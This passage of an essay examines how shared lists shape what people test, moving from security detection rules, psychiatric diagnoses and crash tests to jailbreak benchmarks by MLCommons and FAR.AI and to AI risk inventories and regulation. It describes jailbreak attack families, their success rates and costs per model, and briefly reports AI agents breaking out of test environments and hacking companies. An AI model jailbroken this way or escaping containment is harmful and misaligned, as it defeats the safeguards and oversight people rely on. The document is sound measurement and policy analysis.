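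Virkud and colleagues compared the detection rules of three commercial products, which covered 48% to 55% of the techniques. For the two products that published risk scores, coverage fell to about a quarter when the researchers counted only the rules that the companies considered high-risk.

Fifty-three of the techniques were not covered by any of the products. The researchers could suggest a practical reason for 51 of these. Some techniques look too much like normal activity, so a rule to detect them would set off constant false alarms. Others happen outside the computers the product monitors, such as when an intruder studies a company's social media. A company that aimed for full coverage could therefore end up with a worse product.

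These companies had a commercial reason to cover the whole list, but they left about half of it uncovered. That counts against the idea that a popular list automatically determines what people work on. The three products tended to concentrate on the same techniques, but this could be because those are the easiest to detect or the most common.

Products that used the same catalogue also often labelled the same threat differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two products had rules for. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. In one case, two companies had written nearly identical rules but read the catalogue in different, reasonable ways. One chose a label suggesting that the intruder wanted to control the computer, and the other chose a label suggesting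 that the intruder wanted to steal data.

A firm that assesses security risks told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". MITRE advises against using ATT&CK as a checklist, and its staff told the researchers that the most common misconception was that the catalogue is complete. This advice, like the warning on the car fault trees, seems to have had little effect on many of the people who needed it.

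The study is better evidence that the score is misleading than that the catalogue narrowed the companies' search. It left out rules without an ATT&CK label, so it can't show how hard the companies looked for behaviour outside the catalogue.

### Diagnoses as a shared language

In the 1970s schizophrenia seemed to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain, because psychiatrists in the two countries diagnosed it differently. The diagnosis mattered to patients because a new drug, lithium, worked for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association responded with the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which gave explicit criteria for each disorder. Psychiatrists had tested the criteria to see whether different doctors would reach the same diagnosis.

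Some of that agreement depended on arbitrary rules. The DSM requires six months of illness for a diagnosis of schizophrenia, while the World Health Organization's manual requires a main symptom for only one month. A diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the diagnosis may share only one. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, the people who wrote the 1980 edition knew that agreement between doctors didn't make a category valid and expected researchers to establish validity later.

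In *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010), Steven Hyman argues that people came to treat the categories in the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) as real things in nature before anyone had shown that they were, a mistake philosophers call reification. Hyman saw how this happened as director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 1996 to 2001. Grant review panels nearly always required researchers to use DSM criteria, and so did most journals. For researchers, he writes, the diagnoses "controlled the research questions they could ask, and perhaps, even imagine."

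His best example is the treatment of schizophrenia. Drugs can reduce hallucinations and delusions, but many patients remain disabled by poor working memory and difficulty controlling their thoughts. By the late 1990s scientists had useful leads on these cognitive symptoms, yet drug companies had made no serious effort to treat them, partly because the DSM's criteria for schizophrenia didn't mention them. The US Food and Drug Administration took the manual as the consensus of the field, and held that it could not on its own recognise cognitive symptoms as a target for new drugs. It took a series of meetings between the two agencies, universities and drug companies to create a way around this.

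Drug companies could have sold a treatment for the symptoms missing from the list, and doctors already knew that patients had them. The omission still delayed work on one because a regulator relied on the list to decide what companies could seek approval for.

Hyman's evidence from genetics is weaker. He was dismayed that NIMH had paid many research groups to record only enough about patients to make a DSM diagnosis, which made it hard to group them in any other way. When several of these studies found nothing, he suspected the DSM categories were the cause. But he concedes that the genetic methods of the 1990s were also inadequate, so the studies might have failed with better categories too.

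The categories have a good defence. *Problem-sustaining patterns* credits them with helping to replace disputes between rival schools of therapy with decades of research on which treatments work for which diagnoses. Hyman agrees that researchers need a shared language to compare trials, and that regulators need one to judge new drugs. This defence is strongest for 1980, when doctors on either side of the Atlantic couldn't agree who had schizophrenia. It is a weaker reason to keep the same basic categories thirty years later, especially if grant panels have rejected most of the research that might have improved them.

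The American Psychiatric Association revised the DSM in 1987, 1994 and 2000 but kept its basic structure, partly because changes are disruptive. New criteria for a disorder change how common it appears to be and make older drug trials harder to apply. Adding a category to a chatbot test causes similar problems.

Pressure also came from NIMH, which funded research. According to *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications*, Thomas Insel, a later director of NIMH, objected that the DSM's fifth edition still lacked validity, and the institute said it would no longer fund research based on it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dueling Diagnoses* describes several models that could supplement the manual or replace it. NIMH couldn't rewrite the DSM because it didn't own it, but it could stop requiring researchers to use the categories, which its own panels had helped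 make compulsory.

### Who could change the lists

| List | Who could change it | What led to change | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority pollutants | The EPA or Congress; others could petition | A company's request and new chemical data | Three removals after four years, no additions since 1977 |
| Small-overlap test | IIHS | IIHS's own crashes on the other side | Five years |
| ATT&CK | MITRE | Repeated evidence of a method in real attacks | Version 11 was in use by 2022 |
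| DSM | The American Psychiatric Association | Committee reviews and outside criticism | Seven years to the first revision, with the basic structure still in place after thirty |

Having a single owner made revision possible but didn't guarantee it. The EPA had the authority to add chemicals but didn't use it. IIHS could check for an omission with its own equipment and publish the result without a change in the law. Manufacturers then had to respond if they wanted the award. Old entries stayed on these lists mostly because of legal duties, the rules of funders and regulators, and the wish to keep old results comparable. None of the lists works quite like a railway gauge, where a company that changes alone can't run its trains on its neighbours' track.

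These cases suggest that a list becomes harder to change as more institutions attach consequences to it. Those consequences also make people act on it. Manufacturers redesigned 97 vehicles for a rating, while scientists largely ignored the EPA's thirteen research priorities. With only four cases, though, this is a guess.

These lists are also a biased sample, because each was studied after somebody suspected a problem with it. A list that covered its field well would give an auditor little to write about. For example, the older crash test's results were fine on both sides of the car, but they are public only because IIHS ran it as a spot check while studying the test that had gone wrong. IIHS also retired its ratings of children's booster seats in 2024, after most seats on the market had earned the top grade, and a success like that rarely prompts anyone to look for what the ratings missed.

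The bias can also run the other way, because historians wouldn't know to include a failure that a list hid and nobody recorded elsewhere. By contrast, auditors could count unmonitored chemicals because companies had to report many of them to a separate public inventory, and IIHS could look for weaknesses its original test missed by crashing the other side of a car.

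## What a common list makes possible: two AI attack taxonomies

People found the gaps in the pollutant list and the crash tests only after years of use. In 2026 two nonprofits, MLCommons and FAR.AI, each published a taxonomy of attacks on AI models and explained why it wanted a common list and what its own list left out. MLCommons makes the AILuminate safety test, and FAR.AI is a research organisation in Berkeley, California.

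### Three faults in unstructured testing

MLCommons released its first jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025. MLCommons took 1,200 public prompts covering AILuminate's twelve hazard categories, put them to each chatbot as written, and then repeated the test with versions altered by known jailbreak techniques. The same judges marked both sets of answers, which MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes as a "strict, apples-to-apples comparison". The result is a number called the Resilience Gap:

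Resilience Gap = acceptable answers before the attack (%) − acceptable answers under attack (%)

A chatbot that answers 90% of prompts acceptably at first and 70% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

Version 0.5 grouped its attacks under loose descriptive labels. Four months later, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, argued that jailbreak testing needed more structure. They complained that testers often choose attacks without giving a reason, so an auditor can't judge whether the selection represents what real attackers do. Well-publicised attacks, such as role-play, dominate many collections, while less familiar kinds get few prompts or none. Results are also hard to reproduce, because categories overlap and two organisations may put the same prompt in different categories.

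Later figures show how much the mix of attacks can affect the measured success rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models against several kinds of attack. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for four other categories. Suppose 80% of the attacks in one company's collection are role-play and the other 20% are of kinds that succeed 13% of the time. The company would report a success rate of about 31% against these models. A company with the opposite proportions would report about 18% against the same models, and could easily conclude that they were much safer.

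*JailbreakBench* had already made similar complaints in 2024 and offered an open benchmark as the solution. Two years later, Maple, Yucel and colleagues still found that the main jailbreak benchmarks defined harm differently from one another. So far, the field's problem seems to have been too many lists rather than one that is too hard to abandon.

### Four rules for sorting attacks

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues published version 0.7 in February 2026. It presents a taxonomy and a method but no scores, and MLCommons stressed that it was not a benchmark release. It keeps AILuminate's twelve hazards as its base and adds a separate list of attacks, divided into four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower types.

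The categories sort attacks by mechanism, meaning what the attacker does to the prompt. If the same trick works on several hazards, the developer can see that there is one weakness to repair.

This rule helps comparison and can also help testers find something new. They can try any attack on any hazard, and a table of attacks and hazards shows untried pairings as empty cells. With eight attack categories and the eleven hazards that version 1.0 tests, the table has 88 cells. But it has no cell for a failure that needs no attacker, such as sycophancy, or for an attack that doesn't work by altering a prompt.

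Maple, Tapwal and colleagues put each attack in exactly one category. Two people who sort the same attack should then reach the same answer, and a category's success rate should mean the same thing in both their reports. For now, the taxonomy excludes attacks that mix techniques when none clearly dominates.

The one-category rule makes results easier to compare but leaves out some of the attacks that matter most. *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), says that attackers usually build a jailbreak from several techniques, and that combining techniques often makes jailbreaks more effective.

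The taxonomy builders gathered published attacks, sorted them, and revised the categories until every attack had one place and no category needed splitting or merging. Without a stopping rule like this, they could keep revising forever, and nobody could compare one year's results with the next.

A good fit shows only that the categories suit the attacks in the collection, though. Maple and colleagues searched academic databases and curated online lists for sources in English from 2015 to 2025, so unpublished attacks and attacks described only in Chinese, for example, couldn't count against the fit. They also excluded sources that gave too little detail to place an attack with certainty, which made a good fit more likely.

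The same rule doesn't allow a catch-all category. The loss may be small, since people tend to neglect such categories, as the car fault trees showed. The rule also forces the builders to deal with an attack that is hard to classify instead of filing it under "other". It works less well once the list is finished, because a tester who finds something that fits no category has nowhere to record it.

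MLCommons publishes results only for Tier 1, a representative set of attacks that it can implement well. Tiers 2 and 3 are for research and later expansion. A small, well-made set gives more reliable comparisons, but developers have little commercial reason to work on attacks that don't affect their grades. Car makers responded to a similar arrangement by strengthening the side of the car that counted towards the rating. The choice of attacks for Tier 1 also depends partly on how much evidence the literature offers, so a new kind of attack will probably start in a lower tier.

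Maple and colleagues checked eight earlier prompt-attack frameworks against six requirements, including the mechanism and one-category rules. None met more than three, while their own taxonomy met all six. They wrote the requirements themselves, so the result mostly shows that the earlier lists had other purposes. They left government and company risk lists out of the comparison.

### What the scope leaves out

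Version 0.7 covers English prompts that an ordinary user types one at a time. It puts these outside its scope:

- multi-turn attacks, which unfold over a conversation
- attacks in other languages
- tampering with a model or its training data
- weaknesses in the surrounding computer systems
- indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions reach the model through outside material such as a document
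- attacks that mainly deceive people rather than the model

Maple and colleagues say they made these exclusions on purpose. In a conversation, for example, an attacker can adapt to each reply, which makes attacks harder to label and tests harder to control. That is a good reason to start with single prompts if the aim is comparison.

The exclusion also affects which models look safest. Conley and Chang (2026), of Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the models ranked differently on the two kinds of test. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding that ordinary tests miss things. Still, a buyer who relies on a single-prompt ranking could pick a model that does comparatively badly against multi-turn attacks.

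This gap existed before the taxonomy. *Position* (2025), a critique of safety testing for language models, had already listed single-turn and English-only datasets among the field's common problems, and MLCommons acknowledged both limits in version 0.5. Version 0.7 turned an existing habit into a written rule. The rule may make the habit harder to break, but it also lets a buyer see what nobody has tested. With an informal collection of attacks, the buyer would have to work that out from the prompts.

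### Provisions for new attacks

Maple and colleagues warn against "prematurely freezing a structure" that reflects only the first evidence. To check for this, they alternated between asking what kinds of attack an expert would expect to see on the list and re-sorting the collection as it grew.

They also have a procedure for attacks that fit no existing category. Someone first describes what is new about the attack and proposes a new branch. The team then looks for other attacks that work the same way, adds the branch provisionally and sorts the whole collection again. The branch stays only if it explains something the old categories didn't and still sorts attacks by what is done to the prompt. An attack known from a single case will therefore probably not get its own category, much as MITRE waits for repeated evidence before adding a technique to ATT&CK. This keeps the list stable but delays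 adding categories for attacks that really are new.

The working group can admit an attack without waiting for the literature search if it agrees that the attack has had substantial press coverage, has spread rapidly among practitioners or has attracted interest from bodies that write standards and benchmarks. This faster route is sensible, because some important jailbreaks circulate online before anyone writes a paper about them. But it favours famous attacks, which is the bias that Maple and colleagues set out to correct.

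*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about them. If those researchers keep quiet, MLCommons will not learn of their discoveries through the literature search or press coverage.

Another rule makes the list easier to extend: new attack types must go under existing branches, without moving any attack already sorted. If results are reported separately for each attack category, a new category adds a row and the old rows stay comparable, although any overall grade still changes.

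It is too early to tell how well these provisions work. Version 1.0 came out eight months after the taxonomy and used it without revision, which could reflect stability or inertia. But MLCommons had replaced version 0.5's attack labels within four months, while it kept AILuminate's hazard list throughout. The hazard list already had prompts, judges and grades built around it, so one would expect this pattern if such additions make a list harder to change. The hazard list may also have simply been better, since Ghosh and colleagues had developed it through an open process, whereas the attack labels were improvised.

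### Why a shared list isn't enough for comparison

Version 1.0, released in October 2026, used the taxonomy to test eight models that anyone can download. Maple, Yucel and colleagues chose 24 prompts for each of eleven hazards. They dropped the twelfth, specialised advice, because AILuminate requires only a disclaimer there, which an attacker would ignore. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% before the attacks to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 points. For violent crime, it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

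The average gap in version 0.5 was 19.8 points. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against concluding from the difference between the two versions that models had become much harder to jailbreak in a year, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed. So even an organisation using the same hazard list couldn't compare its results from two consecutive releases.

They also report that three models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before it. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or the judges may have failed to understand the answers. The benchmark can't yet distinguish between these explanations, so a model could get a good result because it didn't understand the prompts.

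Testers also need to agree on what counts as a successful attack. Some studies count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require the answer to do what the attacker wanted. In *GuidedBench*, Huang and colleagues reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their scoring lacked criteria for individual cases. When they wrote scoring guidelines for each question, the variance between evaluators fell by at least 76%.

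Scoring is a problem for version 1.0 too. On a sample marked by people, its automatic judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and failed 37.9% of the acceptable ones. Those error rates can't apply to the main results, where the judges labeled only 18.65% of answers under attack as unsafe. With those error rates, they would have labeled at least 37.9% as unsafe. The human-marked sample presumably had more borderline answers, so the error rates for the main results are unknown.

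One of the eight attack categories is missing from the results because the judges couldn't handle it. MLCommons keeps the specific attacks secret so that developers can't train their models to block only those, which should make a good grade more meaningful. Authorised reviewers can still inspect the attacks, but the public can't check whether the selection is fair, which was part of the original complaint about unstructured testing.

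Version 1.0 is still more useful to a buyer than MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* because it names the models and gives each an overall grade. The earlier version published results without the systems' names.

### The same attacks on four leading models

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI assembled 67 jailbreak techniques to compare the leading commercial models, adapting most of the techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums. Testers can combine the techniques, so unlike MLCommons, they don't have to decide which one is dominant in a mixed attack. The team generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

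In June and July 2026 they ran these against the flagship models of four developers. The test had 360 dangerous requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per area, then the successful ones on 24, and then those that succeeded again on all 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of an area's requests counted as a universal jailbreak.

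| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The estimated cost for the strongest models was at least 240 times that for the weakest. The estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

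*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, points out that developers had usually compared a new model with their own previous one. Such comparisons can mislead. Ten of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.3 in biology, and none worked on Grok 4.5. A customer who heard only about this improvement might have thought Grok 4.5 was well protected, when it was the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak.

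Collecting each developer's own test results would not have revealed the spread either. A high cost for one model and a low cost for another might only have meant that the first developer used weaker attacks. FAR.AI could rule this out because it used the same attacks, requests and scoring for every model. In principle, the same experts could spend equal time on each model without a list, but they would learn as they went, and another team would find it hard to repeat the test.

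The ranking probably isn't specific to FAR.AI's list. In August 2026 F5 Labs, part of another security company, also placed Grok 4.5 last on a leaderboard based on its own tests. It scored 45.20, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports that robustness varies greatly between companies. It attributes improvements mainly to companies' effort on safeguards and only slightly to more capable models. If so, publishing a comparison could help, because a company with a poor result can improve it by investing more in safeguards.

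### What a pass means

FAR.AI used the same techniques to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model fails the standard if known or easily discovered versions of these attacks can reliably get it to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet the standard with defences their competitors already use.

This is probably the best use of a common list. A model that fails against well-known attacks is badly protected, whatever new attacks people invent later. FAR.AI suggests governments make the standard a condition of purchase, and a buyer could reasonably reject a model that fails it. A buyer can conclude much less from a pass, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

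Even for the listed techniques, a system that passes could still have many undiscovered jailbreaks. Finding none in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a true rate of about three in 1,000. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 could still work. The automatic judges were also strict, missing 23.6% of real successes in a sample marked by people. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal.

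The most important omission is attacks that adapt to the target model's responses. Timm and colleagues left these for a later version because they are expensive to run at scale. They also say these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The list is therefore least informative about the models at the top of the table. An attacker with a better method than random search might break one of them for less than $14,000.

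The expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random search, but mostly in the same areas of the same models. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise improved attacks on known weak points and did not uncover different ones. But the expert had to build every attack from the 67 techniques, so the test could not have revealed a weakness that none of them could exploit. FAR.AI could have tested directly whether the list narrowed the search by giving a second expert the same amount of time and no list.

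A public list also becomes less informative as developers respond to it. Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them because companies tend to block the exact versions that circulate widely. If next year's models do better against the 67 techniques, their safeguards could have improved in general, or developers could have only prepared for this test. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and MLCommons keeps all of its own secret, which should help distinguish the two. But testers can only hold back attacks they know about, so these tests can't show how a model would respond to a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

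FAR.AI's choice of hazards also limits its leaderboard. Maple, Yucel and colleagues note that it omits hate, self-harm and non-violent crime, which ordinary chatbot users are more likely to encounter. Timm and colleagues reply in effect that developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model with weak safeguards there is likely to be weak elsewhere too. That is plausible, but strong safeguards against weapons requests don't show that a model will respond well to a suicidal user.

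Neither project's results can yet supply what the other's lack. MLCommons tested only models that anyone can download, and it reports the share of unsafe answers. FAR.AI tested only models that companies run on their own servers, and it reports the cost of finding a jailbreak. No model has a score from both, so a buyer choosing between a downloadable model and a commercial one still can't compare them on the same measure.

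## How far AI risk lists agree and how they can be changed

MLCommons and FAR.AI wrote risk lists for their own tests. Companies, governments and universities have written dozens of others for use in contracts, laws and research. Two projects have compared these lists in detail, and both found that they agree a fair amount on broad headings but much less on specifics.

### What AI companies prohibited in 2024

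*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compared eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 policies from nine AI developers. The company policies are mostly rules on what customers may not do with a model. The researchers, from Stanford, Virginia Tech, the company Virtue AI and elsewhere, read each document line by line and sorted every risk they found into a four-level tree. Its four top-level branches divide into 16 groups, 45 categories and 314 specific risks.

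The researchers sorted the company policies into 13 sets. Only four of the 45 categories appeared in all 13: privacy violations, sensitive types of data, harassment, and a general category for other crimes. Three more appeared in 12. Six categories appeared in only one or two sets. Harm to workers appeared in none, although a 2023 White House executive order had named it.

Companies agree even less on the most specific categories. Harassment has 11 subtypes, such as threats, shaming and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company covered more than six. Two testers working from different companies' policies could both report a result for "harassment" after looking for different things.

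The count of 314 also overstates how many separate ideas the policies contain. The researchers combined each kind of activity with each kind of data to get 72 privacy risks, and with each protected group to get 60 discrimination risks. Together these make up 42% of the total. A test with the same number of prompts for each risk would therefore have 42% of its prompts about privacy and discrimination, although nobody had judged these to be the most likely or worst failures.

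A longer list is not necessarily better. DeepSeek had the policies that covered the most categories and was the only one of the nine companies that operated in the EU, the United States and China. Some Chinese entries, such as "subverting state power", reflect rules that the researchers say amount to censorship.

Most of the entries concern what a user might do with a model. None of the 16 groups covers models that pursue their own goals, and only six of the 13 sets explicitly discussed AI systems that operate unsafely without a person in charge. One reason is that the researchers left out developers' plans for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Leaving them out made sense for a study of prohibitions, since the plans don't legally prohibit anything, but a tester who treated AIR 2024 as a complete list would miss the same risks.

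### What the published frameworks cover

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that its team has copied from other people's lists. According to its *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 65 documents that its database held in spring 2025. On average, a document mentioned eight of the 24 subdomains, and the number ranged from one to 19. Discrimination appeared in the most documents (63%) and the welfare of AI systems in the fewest (3%).

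These percentages also make it possible to estimate how much any two lists have in common. If a share *p* of documents mention a subdomain, the chance that two documents picked at random both mention it is about *p*². For discrimination that is 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%. Adding up the chances for all 24 subdomains gives the average number that two documents share:

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₂₄² ≈ 3.6

The same sum for the seven broad domains is about 3.0, so two typical documents share about three of the seven domains but fewer than four of the 24 subdomains.

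Low overlap doesn't always mean disagreement, because some frameworks are meant to cover only one subject. The MIT AI Risk Repository added nine frameworks in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). One covers robots and another covers AI systems that do scientific research, so those two wouldn't be expected to match.

The inventories have categories that cover the fictional chatbot that congratulated a man on stopping his blood thinner. Its answer would fit under MIT's subdomain for false or misleading information, which 37% of the documents mention, or the one for overreliance and unsafe use, which 32% mention. The council's three-category test would still miss the problem. Failures like this one get left out when somebody cuts a long inventory down to a short test.

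The documents also concentrate on risks that arise after a model's release. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, placing 62% after an AI system's release and 13% before it. The sources didn't make the timing of the other 25% clear. Some imbalance is reasonable because most people only encounter a system after its release, but a developer can also lose control of a model while still testing it. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), AI agents have recently broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems. The committee counts weak controls on training, containment and internal use among the gaps in Britain's rules.

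### The lists that developers have to work with

Inventories can be long because nobody has to test everything in them. Lists that come with duties are much shorter.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to always assess four risks. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists them as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. In doing so, they must consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (make things up), and its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do), as well as its capabilities. The law firm BCLP notes that an appendix lists types of systemic risk and the capabilities that could cause them, and that this longer list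 is not exhaustive.

The Code has a short compulsory list of risks and an open-ended duty to search for others. The list will probably get more attention, because a regulator can easily check whether a developer assessed cyber offence but would find it much harder to check whether the developer looked hard enough for risks that nobody had named. Sycophancy is a propensity, so a developer could assess it under the open-ended duty, but only if it decided for itself that flattery creates a systemic risk.

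The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also limits the chapter to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems". If the council's supplier had built its chatbot on another company's model, the supplier would have no duties under this chapter.

Developers have their own lists in their frontier safety frameworks, which AIR 2024 left out. Britain helped start this practice. Ministers said in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that they had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit that November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that nine developers' policies set capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the developer adds new safeguards.

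*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the frameworks tend to focus on categories fixed in advance, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and that most do very little to identify unknown risks. However, METR points out that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise the risks of particular uses of AI, while other developers concentrate on catastrophes.

The EU's list is probably pulling these frameworks closer together. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A developer without a framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on what existing policies have in common. Developers who use the template save work and start with the same categories.

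The White House has the shortest list, which contains only cyberattacks. In August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for testing whether the most advanced American models can carry them out, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. President Trump had ordered the framework on 2 June. The subject seemed timely, because AI agents had broken into several real companies by the time officials finished.

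The table compares the three lists with the documents in MIT's collection. MIT's subdomains match the other lists' categories only roughly. For example, one subdomain covers both hacking and weapons.

| Risk | EU Code | Developers' frameworks | White House tests | Share of MIT's documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Always assessed | Typical | Yes | 57% |
| CBRN weapons | Always assessed | Typical | No | 57% |
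| Loss of control | Always assessed | Varies | No | 48% |
| Harmful manipulation | Always assessed | Varies | No | 51% |
| Discrimination | If the developer identifies it | Not typical | No | 63% |
| Privacy violations | If the developer identifies it | Not typical | No | 59% |
| Overreliance on AI | If the developer identifies it | Not typical | No | 32% |

Hacking is the only risk on all three lists. Discrimination, the most common subject in the MIT collection, is not a fixed entry on the EU's compulsory list or in the White House tests.

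AIR 2024 found a similar drop within EU law. The EU's data protection law and AI Act, including explanatory passages that have no legal force, mentioned risks in 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven. The researchers say policymakers often decide what to make mandatory based on what companies can feasibly do. In 1977, the EPA similarly preferred pollutants that laboratories already had samples to test against.

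### Ethics lists and safety lists

The split between discrimination and weapons partly reflects two research communities. AI ethics researchers have mostly studied systems that employers, police forces and public services already use on people, so their lists tend to start with bias and privacy. AI safety researchers have worried more about what very capable models could do, on their own or when used by an attacker, so their lists tend to start with weapons and loss of control. Many people work on both, but the two traditions are still easy to recognise in official documents.

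The British government, for example, said its 2023 summit would focus on misuse, loss of control and societal harms, which in principle left room for both traditions. Critics thought the safety side had taken over. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* describes a parliamentary committee's report and a think tank's earlier warning about the summit's focus on existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity. Baroness Stowell wanted ministers to deal with a more immediate problem, developers' use of copyrighted material without permission or payment.

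Three years later, two parliamentary committees published quite different lists. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in AI safety rules, mostly concerning the most advanced models. Among other things, it wants the government to have powers to inspect models before release and stop their deployment.

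The lists overlap. Both committees want people who have been harmed to be able to get redress, and the November report has a chapter on digital rights. The matter is probably still open. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Elizabeth Rough (2026) describes the subject as an emerging concept, with continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

A split like this isn't necessarily a fault. The EU has data protection law and rules for high-risk uses of AI, so the drafters of the Code could reasonably expect other officials to handle many of the discrimination and privacy risks. That works only if those officials actually handle them. The code reviewers who missed a badly protected password also assumed that someone else would check security. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators had some responsibility for AI but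 nobody coordinated them, and warned that people would be left unprotected.

### Agreeing on a risk but not on how much is too much

Two developers may list the same risk but mean different things by it. One could list hacking because it doesn't want its model to help a beginner steal passwords, while another could care only about attacks that shut down a power grid. If both report an "acceptable" level of hacking risk, a buyer can't tell which model is safer.

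METR (2025) found no consensus on how to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The December 2025 review of developers' frameworks scored every developer below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

The House of Commons committee put this problem first among its ten gaps, describing it as a lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, and that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but only with the developers' cooperation. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing guarantees that anyone will act.

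Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave Parliament four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification, and using AI for good. He said he hoped they would start a conversation about global guardrails, "because then we are all talking the same language" (transcript published by the committee's chair in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026). A shared language is the usual argument for a common list. But the four principles don't define which harms are unacceptable or set any threshold, so for now they don't fill the first gap the committee identified.

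Firmer definitions would make test results easier to compare, but once in law they could become as hard to change as the EPA's list of pollutants. The committee seems aware of this, since it also wants regulation to become more flexible. It will be difficult to have both, because developers can lobby ministers to weaken any definition that is easy to revise.

### Who can change the lists

Developers can change their own lists at any time. When OpenAI rewrote its usage policies between 2023 and 2024, it removed the categories for depicting violence and for military use. It also said less about some kinds of fraud and more about political manipulation and defamation. AIR 2024 speculates that the removals reflected a change of focus or of legal strategy.

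If anything, these lists are too easy to change, so lock-in is clearly not the problem here. The review of safety frameworks found that some revisions had made developers' commitments weaker or less specific. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. The EU Code limits this freedom a little. Under its first commitment, as *AI Act Documents* reproduces it, each signatory creates, implements and updates its own framework, but can't drop any of the four compulsory risks without breaking the Code.

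The MIT team also controls its own list, and it invites suggestions through a public form. It released four versions between August 2024 and December 2025, and the database grew from about 770 risks to more than 1,700 over that time. The categories hardly changed, going from seven domains and 23 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2024 update* (2024) to seven domains and 24 subdomains now. The added subdomain is probably multi-agent risks, which are failures caused by several AI systems interacting. It is the last entry in the list, and only 5% of the documents in the 2025 analysis mentioned it.

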